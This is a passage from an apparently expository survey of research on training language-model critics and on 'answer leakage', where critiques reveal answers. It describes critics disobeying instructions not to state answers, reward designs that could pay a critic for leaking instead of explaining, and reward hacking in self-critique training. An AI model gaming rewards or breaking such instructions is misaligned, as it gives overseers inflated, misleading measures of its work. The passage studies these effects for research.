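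The other ablations also used 10,000 examples. Training on easier problems raised the F1 to 42.3%, while training on harder ones lowered it to 38.1%. Tang and colleagues suggest that simpler problems have clearer concepts and so lead to more precise critiques. Alternatively, the critic may fall back on comparing answers when it can't follow a hard solution, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The F1 was 41.0% when three-quarters of the examples were critiques of wrong solutions, and 38.1% when three-quarters were critiques of right ones. It made little difference which of the seven models had written the solutions.

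### Telling the critic less, or telling it to keep quiet

Other methods for producing critique data differ mainly in how much information they give the critic. Critic-CoT used GPT-4 Turbo to write critiques for training Llama-3-70B, and gave GPT-4 Turbo more information on MATH than on GSM8K. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave its critic only the verdict. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gave its critic neither the answer nor the verdict.

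| Method | What the critic sees besides the problem and solution | What must stay out of the critique | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIT | A correct reference solution | The analysis of the reference, which the training text omits | The direct critic must find no error in the correction |
| Critic-CoT, GSM8K | Nothing | Nothing, since there is no reference or hint to hide | The verdict must be right, and any correction must reach the right answer |
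| Critic-CoT, MATH, wrong solutions | A reference solution and a hint that there could be a mistake | Any sign of the reference or the hint | The same as on GSM8K |
| Critic-CoT, MATH, right solutions | A hint that every step is correct | Any sign of the hint | The critic must find no error |
| Double-Checker | The verdict | Direct solutions, and the fact that the critic knew the verdict | For wrong solutions, the revised answer must match the key |
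| Critique-Guided Distillation | Nothing | The critic has no answer key to conceal | None for correctness |

Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the reference solutions for MATH because the problems are hard and they wanted to avoid paying for repeated attempts that might never produce a valid critique. On GSM8K, they instead let it try up to 16 times.

They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to avoid phrases that implied it was using a reference, and a second pass removed any that remained, such as "According to the reference". This changes the wording but not the reasoning. "According to the reference, the answer is $75, so step 2 is wrong" becomes "The answer is $75, so step 2 is wrong." The critique still depends on an answer that the trained critic won't have, but it no longer contains the phrase that would have shown this to a reader.

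The manual check covered 300 entries each from GSM8K and MATH: 100 critiques of wrong solutions, 100 corrections and 100 critiques of right answers. Critiques of wrong solutions were valid about equally often on both datasets, even though MATH is much harder, and the references may have helped. All the critiques of right answers were valid on GSM8K, compared with 92% on MATH, where the other 8% approved solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

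The check established whether a critique was accurate, but not how GPT-4 Turbo had arrived at it. The model could have found the error in step 2 by reading the step or by noticing where the reference differed, and the critique would count as valid either way.

Critic-CoT's training results don't settle the question either. After training, revision added 1.6 points on GSM8K, where GPT-4 Turbo had written the critiques without the answer, and 0.2 points on MATH, where it had the reference for wrong solutions. The difference in difficulty between the two datasets could explain the gap. In an ablation that used only the first of two batches of MATH data, revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had written that batch with references and hints, so leakage may be the cause. But about 98% of the batch's critiques were of wrong solutions, and a critic trained on such a set will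 learn to reject too much, as Gemini did after STaR training. The trained critic caught 93.7% of wrong answers, but only 64.6% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The second batch changed both things. About 44% of its critiques were of correct solutions, and the model wrote the critiques itself, with GPT-4 Turbo and its hints used only after 16 failed attempts. With both batches, revision no longer lowered accuracy, but it is unclear which change was responsible.

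### A critic that knows only the verdict

Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 as the critics in Double-Checker and gave them separate prompts for right and wrong solutions. In the prompt for wrong solutions, they tell the critic that the solution is incorrect, ask for an analysis and suggestions for improvement, and forbid it to "provide direct solutions" or to mention that it already knew the verdict. The reply template already has "Incorrect" filled in as the overall judgment.

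This leaves the critic much more to do than a reference solution would, because it knows there is an error but still has to find it. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find how many of 900 residents own all four items. The critique explains that the solution confuses residents who own exactly two or three items with overlapping groups, and it suggests inclusion–exclusion, a standard way of counting overlaps, without mentioning the answer, 73.

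The critic is still given the verdict, though, which the trained model has to reach alone. A critic told that a solution is wrong will look for something to criticise, and if it can't find the real error, it may object to a sound step or give only general advice. The filter might not catch this. Xu and colleagues make another call to a strong reasoning model, which revises the solution given the critique, and they keep the example if the new answer matches the key. But the reviser could ignore a poor critique and solve the problem from scratch.

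Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on only 1,730 examples, some of which were ordinary solutions. The smaller model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.1% to 61.9%. Training it on the same problems without critiques raised the average only to 53.9%. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the smaller model scored 57.3% without revising and 66.5% after up to three rounds of revision. Revising raised the larger model's score on this test by only about two points.

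Some of the smaller model's average gain came from GPQA, where its score rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. The original score was below chance, so missing or unreadable answers may explain part of the improvement, as with CorrectBench. That explanation seems less likely for the AIME, where the model scored 57.3% before revising.

### A critique that the student reads but never writes

In Critique-Guided Distillation, by contrast, the student answers a problem, and a larger teacher critiques the answer and then writes an improved solution. The student learns to produce that solution from the problem, its own answer and the critique. After training, it receives only the problem and answers once.

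The student never learns to write a verdict it can't justify. Leaking the answer would cause a different problem here. The teacher has no answer key, but it may solve the problem while writing its critique and state the answer. If the critique contains an answer such as "$75", the student can learn to copy that number into its solution, which won't help later, when there is no critique to copy from. The teacher could also be wrong, and the training procedure doesn't check whether the improved solution is right.

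The method nevertheless improved accuracy when no critiques were used. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 41.3% to 46.9%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary distillation from the same teacher. A student that had only learned to copy from critiques should not have outperformed ordinary distillation on problems without critiques.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They trained models on about 10,000 problems, keeping the student answers and improved solutions the same and changing only the critique. The figures are average percentages over three runs.

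| Critique shown during training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critique of the student's own answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| A critique of an unrelated problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques helped on all three tests, though on the AIME they led to only about one more solved problem out of 30 than the generic text did. A relevant critique could both explain the error and state the answer, while the generic text did neither, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Testing the relevant critiques with the answers deleted would have done so.

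### Whether anyone measured the leakage

None of the four papers reports how often its critiques stated an answer, or reached a verdict, that the critic could not have worked out from the solution alone. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues came close when they compared the wording of 50,000 critiques with that of the improved solutions. The two shared 16.6% of individual tokens but only 5.7% of adjacent token pairs, which is evidence that the solutions did not copy the critiques' phrasing. But a final answer may be only one or two tokens long, so a critique could give it away and barely change these percentages.

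For SCRIT, the most useful evidence is where the critic located the first error. A critic that approves every step and rejects only the result would place the error at the end. Tang and colleagues found that their critic placed most errors in earlier steps, much like the errors that people had marked in a separate benchmark. This suggests that the critic usually did more than compare final answers. It doesn't rule out a critic that compares the two solutions line by line and objects at the first difference, because that critic would also place most errors early.

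One way to detect such a critic would be to give it a reference with a deliberate mistake and see whether it rejects a correct solution. Another would be to have the same model critique the same solutions with and without the reference, apply the same filter to both sets of critiques, and count the errors it found only with the reference. SCRIT's comparison of direct and contrastive critics comes close to this second test, but it measures the models trained on the critiques, so it can't show how much of any single critique came from reading the solution rather than the reference.

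## Critics that state the answer: the DeepCritic revision test

SCRIT's critic knew the answer because Tang and colleagues gave it a reference solution. A critic without a reference solution can also reveal the answer unintentionally, by solving the problem while it checks the Generator's solution. The Generator then gets the same help as it would from an answer-revealing prompt. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepCritic* when they compared their critic with a competitor.

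### Training a critic to find the first wrong step

DeepCritic is a 7-billion-parameter critic model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It comments on a solution one step at a time, stops at the first step with an error and gives that step's number, or −1 if it finds no error.

DeepCritic's training began with about 4,500 long critiques by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled each step as right or wrong. The larger model saw the problem and the solution, but not the labels or a reference answer. It critiqued each step, then wrote a second critique that either checked the step another way or looked for flaws in the first. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 second critiques per step and picked one whose verdict matched the human label. They kept a solution only if every step ended with the right verdict. In the resulting dataset,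 the first critique had approved 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps, and the second corrected those verdicts. The model then merged the two critiques into one. Unlike SCRIT's critiques, these are answer-blind, and Yang and colleagues used the human labels only to filter them.

After fine-tuning the critic on this data, DeepCritic trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for the right final judgment and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the critique contains the answer or would help anyone revise the solution.

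The critic's F1 score for judging solutions and locating errors, averaged over six test sets, rose from 34.1% to 54.1% after fine-tuning and to 67.1% after reinforcement learning on 40,700 human-labelled examples. Another version, trained on 14,200 automatically labelled examples, reached 63.5%. To make those labels, Yang and colleagues cut solutions off after each step, had a model finish them several times, and looked for the step after which no continuation reached the right answer. GPT-4o scored 58.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of DeepCritic's size, scored 63.4%.

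### Two critics and two Generators

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the critiques helped with revision. Two Generators, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, attempted 500 MATH problems and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. A critic checked each solution, and the Generator revised only those that the critic rejected. The revision prompt contained the critique, a warning that there "might be some problems" in the solution, and a request for a refined solution. The critic had no answer key, so it could also do harm by rejecting correct solutions.

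Yang and colleagues told the DeepSeek critic to stop after the first wrong step and not to produce the final answer, but it often continued to the end of the problem and gave the right answer. They therefore listed its results separately, under the heading "answer leakage".

The figures below are percentages of all the problems in each test.

| Generator and test | Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
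|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| 7B, MATH | DeepCritic | 4.6 | 1.4 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| 7B, MATH | DeepSeek, leaking | 7.2 | 1.2 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| 7B, AIME | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 7B, AIME | DeepCritic | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 7B, AIME | DeepSeek, leaking | 8.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| 72B, MATH | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
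| 72B, MATH | DeepCritic | 7.0 | 2.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| 72B, MATH | DeepSeek, leaking | 7.4 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| 72B, AIME | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| 72B, AIME | DeepCritic | 5.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| 72B, AIME | DeepSeek, leaking | 3.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 15.0 |

The smaller Generator got 130 of the 500 MATH problems wrong at first. With DeepCritic it corrected 23 of them, a rescue rate of 17.7%, and with the leaking critic it corrected 36, or 27.7%. Retention was about 98% with both critics, so nearly all of the leaking critic's advantage came from rescues.

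The larger Generator corrected 35 of 115 wrong answers with DeepCritic and 37 with the leaking DeepSeek critic. It also changed ten right answers to wrong ones with DeepCritic but only five with the DeepSeek critic, which accounts for most of the latter's seven-problem lead. Leakage might also explain part of this difference, because a critic that wrongly rejects a solution but then works out the right answer leads the Generator back to its original answer. But the DeepSeek critic may instead have rejected fewer right solutions. On AIME, the results with the two critics differed by two problems out of 60 for the smaller Generator and by none for the larger one, which is too few to rank the critics.

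### What the higher score measures

DeepCritic located errors more accurately than the DeepSeek critic (67.1% to 63.4%), yet revision with the DeepSeek critic produced more right answers. This can happen because a critic can raise accuracy after revision by explaining the error or by supplying the answer. On the coat problem, a critic could explain that step 2 takes 25% of the old price. It could also get step 2 completely wrong, solve the problem its own way and end with "The answer is $75." The Generator's revision would probably be marked correct after the second critique, perhaps more reliably than after the first. Yang and colleagues separate the results for this reason, as they regard them as biased by the DeepSeek critic's own ability to solve the problems.

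Someone who only wants right answers may not mind if the critic states them. Unlike SCRIT's critic, the DeepSeek critic had no privileged information, so the two models found the right answers on their own. But if the critic supplies the answers, the Generator may be unnecessary. The smaller Double-Checker model, also derived from DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.3% on the 2024 AIME before revising. If the DeepSeek critic can solve even half as many of these problems, asking it for the answers directly would work better than having it criticise the Generator, which scores 15.0% after revising.

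The distinction matters more for supervision. Yang and colleagues present DeepCritic's five-point gain with the 72-billion-parameter Generator as a sign that a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A critic that helps by solving the problem itself can't do that, because it can't help with problems it is unable to solve.

DeepCritic's critiques also sometimes reveal the answer. In one published example, the problem is to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. While checking step 3 of a five-step solution, DeepCritic computes the final result and writes that the correct remainder is 1, not 3. In another, the sum of four consecutive positive even integers is a perfect square, and the task is to find the least possible sum. While correctly objecting to a false claim about divisibility, DeepCritic shows that the first integer must equal *k*² − 3 for some whole number *k*. The Generator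 then only has to try small values of *k* to find 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. The printed critique doesn't contain the number 36, but it leaves little of the problem to solve. Some of the gain from 74.0% to 77.2% may therefore also come from copying or near-copying.

### Controls that separate help from copying

The simplest control is to send the same rejected solutions back with the same request but no critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, mainly on summaries of a particular aspect of a text. They trained models for "direct refinement", which improves an answer without a critique, and "conditional refinement", which uses one. Large models improved their summaries more with critiques than without, but only when the experimenters sampled several critiques and picked good ones. The extra computation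 this took may account for some of the advantage. Small models didn't improve either way.

A more recent paper shows how much a test without this control can mislead. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the issues in naturalistic examples with feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. Most of the large model's repairs evidently didn't require feedback, but about half of the small model's did.

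Comparing revisions made with and without a critique shows whether the critique adds anything, but not what it adds. In one of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, adding two six-digit numbers, a valid critique had to give the position of a wrong digit and its correct value. If only one digit is wrong, a model can use such a critique to fix the answer without doing any addition.

Yang and colleagues could have tested the effect of the leaked answers more directly by cutting off each of the DeepSeek critic's comments after the first error, where it should have stopped, and running the smaller Generator again. Accuracy near 80.0% would mean the leaked answers had contributed little, while accuracy below DeepCritic's 77.2% would mean they accounted for the whole advantage. Deleting only the final number is a weaker control, because the Generator could still get $75 from "100 × 0.75 = [masked]"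 with one multiplication.

Planting a wrong answer in the critique directly measures how often the Generator copies. The experimenter changes "$75" to "$70", leaves the explanation alone and counts how many revised solutions end in $70. A Generator that uses the explanation should still reach $75, or at least flag the contradiction in the critique. The edit has to be inconspicuous. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) describe a suitable procedure in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They used it to test whether small models could detect bad reasoning. They had a larger model insert a wrong answer in the middle of a chain of reasoning and carry it through to the end with as few changes as possible. They discarded versions whose length changed by more than 15% or that contained a giveaway word such as "error".

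It also helps to know how accurately the critic solves the problems itself, especially if this is recorded for each problem. If revision helps only on problems that the critic can solve alone, the critic may be passing on its answers. But a model may also need to understand a problem well enough to solve it before it can find errors in someone else's solution, so this comparison needs to be combined with one of the other controls. Corrections on problems that the critic gets wrong would be much stronger evidence of useful criticism, as long as they outnumber the corrections from revision without a critique.

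### How to detect a leaked answer

Removing leaked answers from a test or a critic's training data requires a way to find them. Two recent studies built detectors for reasoning that one model passes to another, where the second model might use the reasoning or just copy its result.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write out its reasoning on a problem, then cut the text into ten parts. A weaker model received the first part, the first two, and so on. It either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

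Cheng and colleagues looked for the earliest part that contained the right answer. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they used a string rule to search for that number standing alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the answer can appear in too many forms for such a rule, so they used another model as a judge. They instructed it to accept only a complete statement of the answer, and not to solve the task itself or combine hints from separate places. They checked 50 examples from each test by hand and agreed with the judge every time.

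When the weaker models had to answer immediately on AIME, 94.5% of their first right answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The string rule probably places some leaks too early, because a small number such as 8 can appear in a calculation by chance. Correcting for this would lower the first figure and raise the second.

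A Generator can reason before it answers when revising its solution, so even if a critique contains the answer, the Generator may not have copied it. Some of the weaker models' early successes would have happened without help, since one of them solved 45.6% of the AIME problems alone. But Cheng and colleagues identified 494 cases in which a model failed without the borrowed reasoning and succeeded when given a part that didn't yet contain the answer. In about half of these cases, that part mainly set up an approach, and in most of the others it already derived something concrete.

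A detector that looks only for complete answers can miss a gradual leak. A ZebraLogic answer is a grid of many entries. When models had to answer immediately, 40.1% of their first correct answers came before the text contained a complete solution. But by the time they first succeeded, the text contained 82.8% of the entries on average. When models could continue reasoning, that average was only 37.7%.

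Roytburg and colleagues scored 12 reasoning models by giving partial versions of their reasoning to two small models and measuring how often the small models reached the right answer. A model could earn a high score by explaining its work well or by mentioning the answer early, so they checked the resulting ranking with detectors for stated answers. For MATH, they wrote rules to find the right answer in a final box, after "therefore" or in phrases such as "the answer is". For GPQA and a set of LSAT logic questions, a model judged whether a sentence committed to one of the options.

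These detectors matched human labels less well than Cheng and colleagues' judge did. On MATH, 92% of the sentences that the rules flagged did state the answer, but the rules missed 26% of such statements. On GPQA and LSAT, two-thirds of the sentences that this test's judge flagged did state the answer, and it missed 14% of the real statements on GPQA and 29% on LSAT. The GPQA figures rest on only seven real statements among 37 labelled sentences. The two judges also had different tasks. Cheng and colleagues' judge looked for the first complete answer in a long text, while this test's judge had to tell a commitment from a tentative remark in a single sentence.

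When Roytburg and colleagues left out every partial text that contained a detected answer, the new ranking resembled the old one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87 on MATH, 0.92 on LSAT and 0.61 on GPQA. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from first to fourth on LSAT and from second to ninth on GPQA. OpenReasoning-32B, which had been first on GPQA and second on the other two tests, came first on all three. Leakage had therefore changed the apparent winner on MATH and LSAT, even though it had left most of those two rankings nearly intact.

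The small models also received reasoning that had gone wrong naturally. Even with this flawed reasoning, the models whose sound reasoning had helped most still tended to lead the small models to more right answers than the others did. If a text helped only by supplying an answer to copy, those models should have done the most damage when they were wrong. The small models' accuracy was 33 points lower on average than with sound reasoning, so the errors probably misled them often. But models tend to go wrong on harder problems, which would lower accuracy even without copying.

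### Feedback from a critic that knows the answer but must not reveal it

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, applied masking on a large scale to test how much models could improve with nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, the full solution if there was one, and all earlier attempts. It then wrote feedback on what had gone wrong, without revealing the answer. The solver tried again, for up to ten rounds.

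The critic was instructed not to reveal the answer, and a filter then searched its feedback for the correct answer and replaced it with "[masked]". The filter also masked different ways of writing the correct letter on multiple-choice questions and known alternative names on trivia questions. For long multiplication, Jiang and colleagues masked the partial products too, because the solver could otherwise have just added them up. On other mathematics problems, the intermediate steps remained. The feedback is therefore still answer-conditioned, and some of it may be a reference solution with one number missing.

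The detailed feedback helped much more than a bare verdict. Llama-4-Maverick finished at 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. These gains could come from explanations of the error, partial solutions, or both.

GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. But Llama-4-Maverick, told only whether each answer was right, reached 85.9% in up to ten rounds. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues observed that models kept returning to one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong. Accuracy improved when the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those already rejected.

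None of the models reached its target accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback successfully. On AIME, even the best fell 15% to 25% short. Two Claude 3.7 models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% on a version that used the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic. Neither the solver's confidence nor its familiarity with the topic explained the shortfall.

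A model classified the Claude models' remaining failures and labelled between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test, as "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But one published example of resistance, from Llama-4-Scout, is hard to blame on the solver. The solver was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. The critic hinted that another cereal came first and suggested reviewing the historical timeline, but gave no fact that would identify the crop. The solver chose wheat again. A critic can explain an error in a mathematics problem and leave the solver to work out the rest, but on a question of fact, there may be little to explain without revealing the answer.

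## Rewarding a critic when the revision succeeds: RefCritic

DeepCritic's reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for correct judgments, whether or not its critiques led to better revisions. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025; a different group from SCRIT's) found that a critic can become much better at judging solutions and still be almost no use for revising them.

RefCritic used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to write critiques, kept about 10,000 that had the right verdict, and fine-tuned two smaller models on them: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Each smaller model then criticised solutions written by the same model before fine-tuning. On the 2025 AIME, fine-tuning raised the Qwen critic's share of correct verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. Accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with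 14.4% without revision.

Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, and that their advice was vague or just restated the problem. The verdict score may also overstate the critics' ability. If the test solutions were an ordinary sample of Qwen's attempts, 85.6% of them were wrong, and a critic that rejected every solution would have scored higher than the fine-tuned one.

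### The two-part reward

Tang and colleagues therefore added a reward for successful revisions. Let *c* be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *ĉ* be the critic's verdict on the same scale. The judgment reward is

*R*ⱼ = 1 if *ĉ* = *c*, and 0 otherwise.

When the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the Generator writes *m* revisions using the feedback, and the revision reward is

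*R*ᵣ = (number of revisions that reach the right answer) / *m*.

In all other cases *R*ᵣ is 0. Training maximises the average of *R*ⱼ + *λR*ᵣ, where *λ* sets the weight of the revisions.

If the critic rejects the $80 answer to the coat problem and six of eight revisions reach $75, its reward with *λ* = 1 is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Its reward would be 0 for approving the $80 answer and 1 for approving a correct answer of $75.

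The revision reward also gives the critic a slight incentive to reject solutions. If the critic estimates that a solution is wrong with probability *w* and that half the revisions will succeed, rejecting earns 1.5*w* on average and approving earns 1 − *w*. Rejecting is then better whenever *w* is above 40%, whereas the threshold would be 50% without the revision reward.

Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the first 600 steps of reinforcement learning use *λ* = 0 and reward only the verdict. The next 300 steps use *λ* = 1. Each step covers 128 solutions with eight critiques each. With eight revisions per critique, the second stage requires up to 8,192 revisions per step.

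### When stating the answer pays

The following is an analysis of the reward, not a finding from the paper. Suppose the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it, so the judgment reward is secure. The critic can give an honest hint, after which a revision succeeds with probability *p*. Or it can solve the problem itself, which it does correctly with probability *s*, and state its answer, which the Generator copies with probability *q*. If revisions that don't copy the answer fail, stating it succeeds with probability *s* × *q*, so it pays more than the hint when

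*s* × *q* > *p*.

These invented values illustrate the two cases, with *λ* = 1:

| | *s* | *q* | *p* | Reward for stating the answer | Reward for the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong critic | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 | 1 + 0.40 = 1.40 |
| Weak critic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 | 1 + 0.20 = 1.20 |

The strong critic does better when it states the answer, but the weak critic does better when it gives the hint, because the Generator copies the weak critic's answers even though they are usually wrong.

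A critic can also give both an explanation and an answer. If the Generator copies the answer with probability *q* and otherwise uses the explanation, a revision succeeds with probability *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p*. Adding the answer to a good explanation therefore raises the success rate whenever *s* is greater than *p*, however often the Generator copies. This condition holds when the critic is more likely to solve the problem than the Generator is to succeed with the explanation alone. The strong critic's success rate rises to 67%, and the weak critic's falls to 11%.

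A low average *s* doesn't remove the incentive to state the answer. Tang and colleagues used an algorithm that compares the eight critiques of the same solution, so the incentive depends on the critic's chance of solving that particular problem. A critic that solves only one problem in ten may be nearly certain to solve some problems, and stating the answer to those would increase its reward.

The first stage of training may also prepare the critic to reveal the answer. A critic can judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, and the verdict reward encourages this as much as it encourages reading the steps. Once the critic has worked out the answer, it can easily include that answer in its feedback.

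### The guards against leakage

Tang and colleagues knew about answer leakage from DeepCritic. Before fine-tuning, they used a rule-based screen to remove critiques that gave wrong verdicts, broke the instructions, or risked revealing the solution. They don't give the rules or the number of critiques removed.

The other safeguard against leaked answers is the critique prompt, which tells the critic not to solve the problem and ends with "Do not expose any answer!" But the reward has no penalty for breaking these instructions, and the paper reports no filter for leaked answers during reinforcement learning. An instruction alone is weak protection, since the DeepSeek critic in the DeepCritic test was given a similar instruction and often revealed the answer anyway.

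The screen may still have helped, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the critic sometimes shows. If the fine-tuned critic rarely stated answers, there would have been little to reward at first. However, the second stage produced about 307,000 critiques, so even behaviour that appeared in one critique in a thousand would have occurred about 300 times.

Whether the critic reveals the answer also depends on which part of its output the Generator reads. In the paper's formulas, the Generator receives only the final feedback, not the reasoning behind it, so the critic could work out the answer without revealing it. But the revision prompt printed in the paper has a slot labelled "critique", which could hold more than the final feedback.

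### Results, and the contribution of the revision reward

With both stages of training, one revision raised Qwen's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 14.4% to 21.2% and the reasoning model's from 49.1% to 56.3%. An ablation on Qwen separates the effect of the revision reward from the effect of longer training. The figures are percentages of problems solved. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

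| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows differ only in the revision reward, which added 1.6, 1.3 and 2.1 points, so most of the improvement came from training that never rewarded a revision. The AIME differences are small for tests of 30 problems, even though Tang and colleagues averaged over many sampled solutions. For the reasoning model, the second stage added 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two tests.

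These results don't show how much the critics leaked. With the revision reward, they may have learned to explain errors better, to state more answers, or both. They may also have leaked answers in the first stage, which had no revision reward, because a critic that solves problems to judge them may state the answers without any incentive to do so.

Some of the other tests are harder to pass by revealing the answer. In one, the critic only removes solutions it considers wrong, and the rest go to a majority vote. The Generator never reads the critique, so stating the answer there can't help. With 64 solutions per problem from the 2024 AIME, the vote scored 16.6% without a critic, 23.8% with the Qwen critic after the first stage and 26.6% after the second. The critic's verdicts evidently became more useful, which would also have raised accuracy after revision.

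On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a critic would have to write a whole program to give away the answer. Accuracy after revision rose from 18.9% to 22.9% for Qwen and from 51.0% to 54.1% for the reasoning model. But accuracy was already 20.9% with the untrained Qwen critic, and the second stage added only 1.1 and 0.5 points. These results therefore provide little evidence that the revision reward taught either critic to give better explanations.

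Both critics also became better at finding the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, where people had marked that step, Qwen's average F1 rose from 49.7% to 68.0%, and the reasoning model's rose from 68.8% to 77.1%. These gains cover the whole of training. Separate figures for each stage would be better evidence about leakage, because if the revision reward improved revisions but not error location, a likely explanation would be that the critiques stated the answers.

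### Other ways to reward a critic for the revision

RefCritic combines the revision reward with a verdict reward. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the verdict reward is needed. In its GSM8K experiments, critics were trained using only the results of revision. When the reward was 1 for a right revised answer, the critics became too cautious: they preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Subtracting the first answer's score from the reward had much the same effect, which makes sense because that score is already fixed when the critic writes, like the first attempt's reward in SCoRe.

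Another reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made the critics too aggressive, because they lost little reward when a revision spoiled a right answer. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages, rewarding verdicts first and then verdicts and revisions together, with a penalty for drifting from its first-stage behaviour. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same problem by separately weighting answers that are corrected, preserved, spoiled or left wrong. Corrections receive the strongest reward and spoiled answers the strongest penalty.

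These designs control when a critic objects but not whether it states the answer, since a copied correction receives the same reward as a reasoned one.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extended the idea to tasks with no single right answer, such as dialogue and summarisation. After each critique, the Generator writes five revisions, and a judge model compares each with the original response in both orders. The critic's reward is the average score, where a preferred revision scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a worse revision 0. Training a critic built on Llama-2-7B this way raised the average from 70.8% to 81.1% over five tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training the same critic on a model's preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3%.

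This is good evidence that a critique's effect is a better training signal than a judge's opinion of it. But the reward doesn't depend on the critique's text, so it can't discourage a critic from doing the Generator's work. In summarisation, the critic could write a better summary inside the critique for the Generator to copy.

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, designed their method, SCOP, to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. One model writes the solution, the critique and the corrections. Bao and colleagues were concerned that if only the final answer counts, a false critique can earn full reward when the correction happens to be right. They therefore reward a critique by

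*m*/*n* + *h*,

where *m* of the *n* corrections written after it are right and *h* is −1 for a "hallucinatory" critique. A critique counts as hallucinatory if it objects to a right solution or approves a wrong one. In the final version, *h* is +1 when the critique avoids this. The penalty therefore punishes false verdicts and has no bearing on stated answers.

One of the paper's examples of a successful critique states the answer. The critique correctly points out that the solution multiplied by *x* twice instead of once, then adds that the result should be 10, not 12. It also describes earlier steps as correct "in both solutions", although a critic in use is given only one solution. The phrase probably comes from the initial training data, which a larger model produced by comparing each wrong solution with a reference solution. If the trained model wrote this critique, as Bao and colleagues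 imply, it had learned to mention a reference solution even when it wasn't given one.

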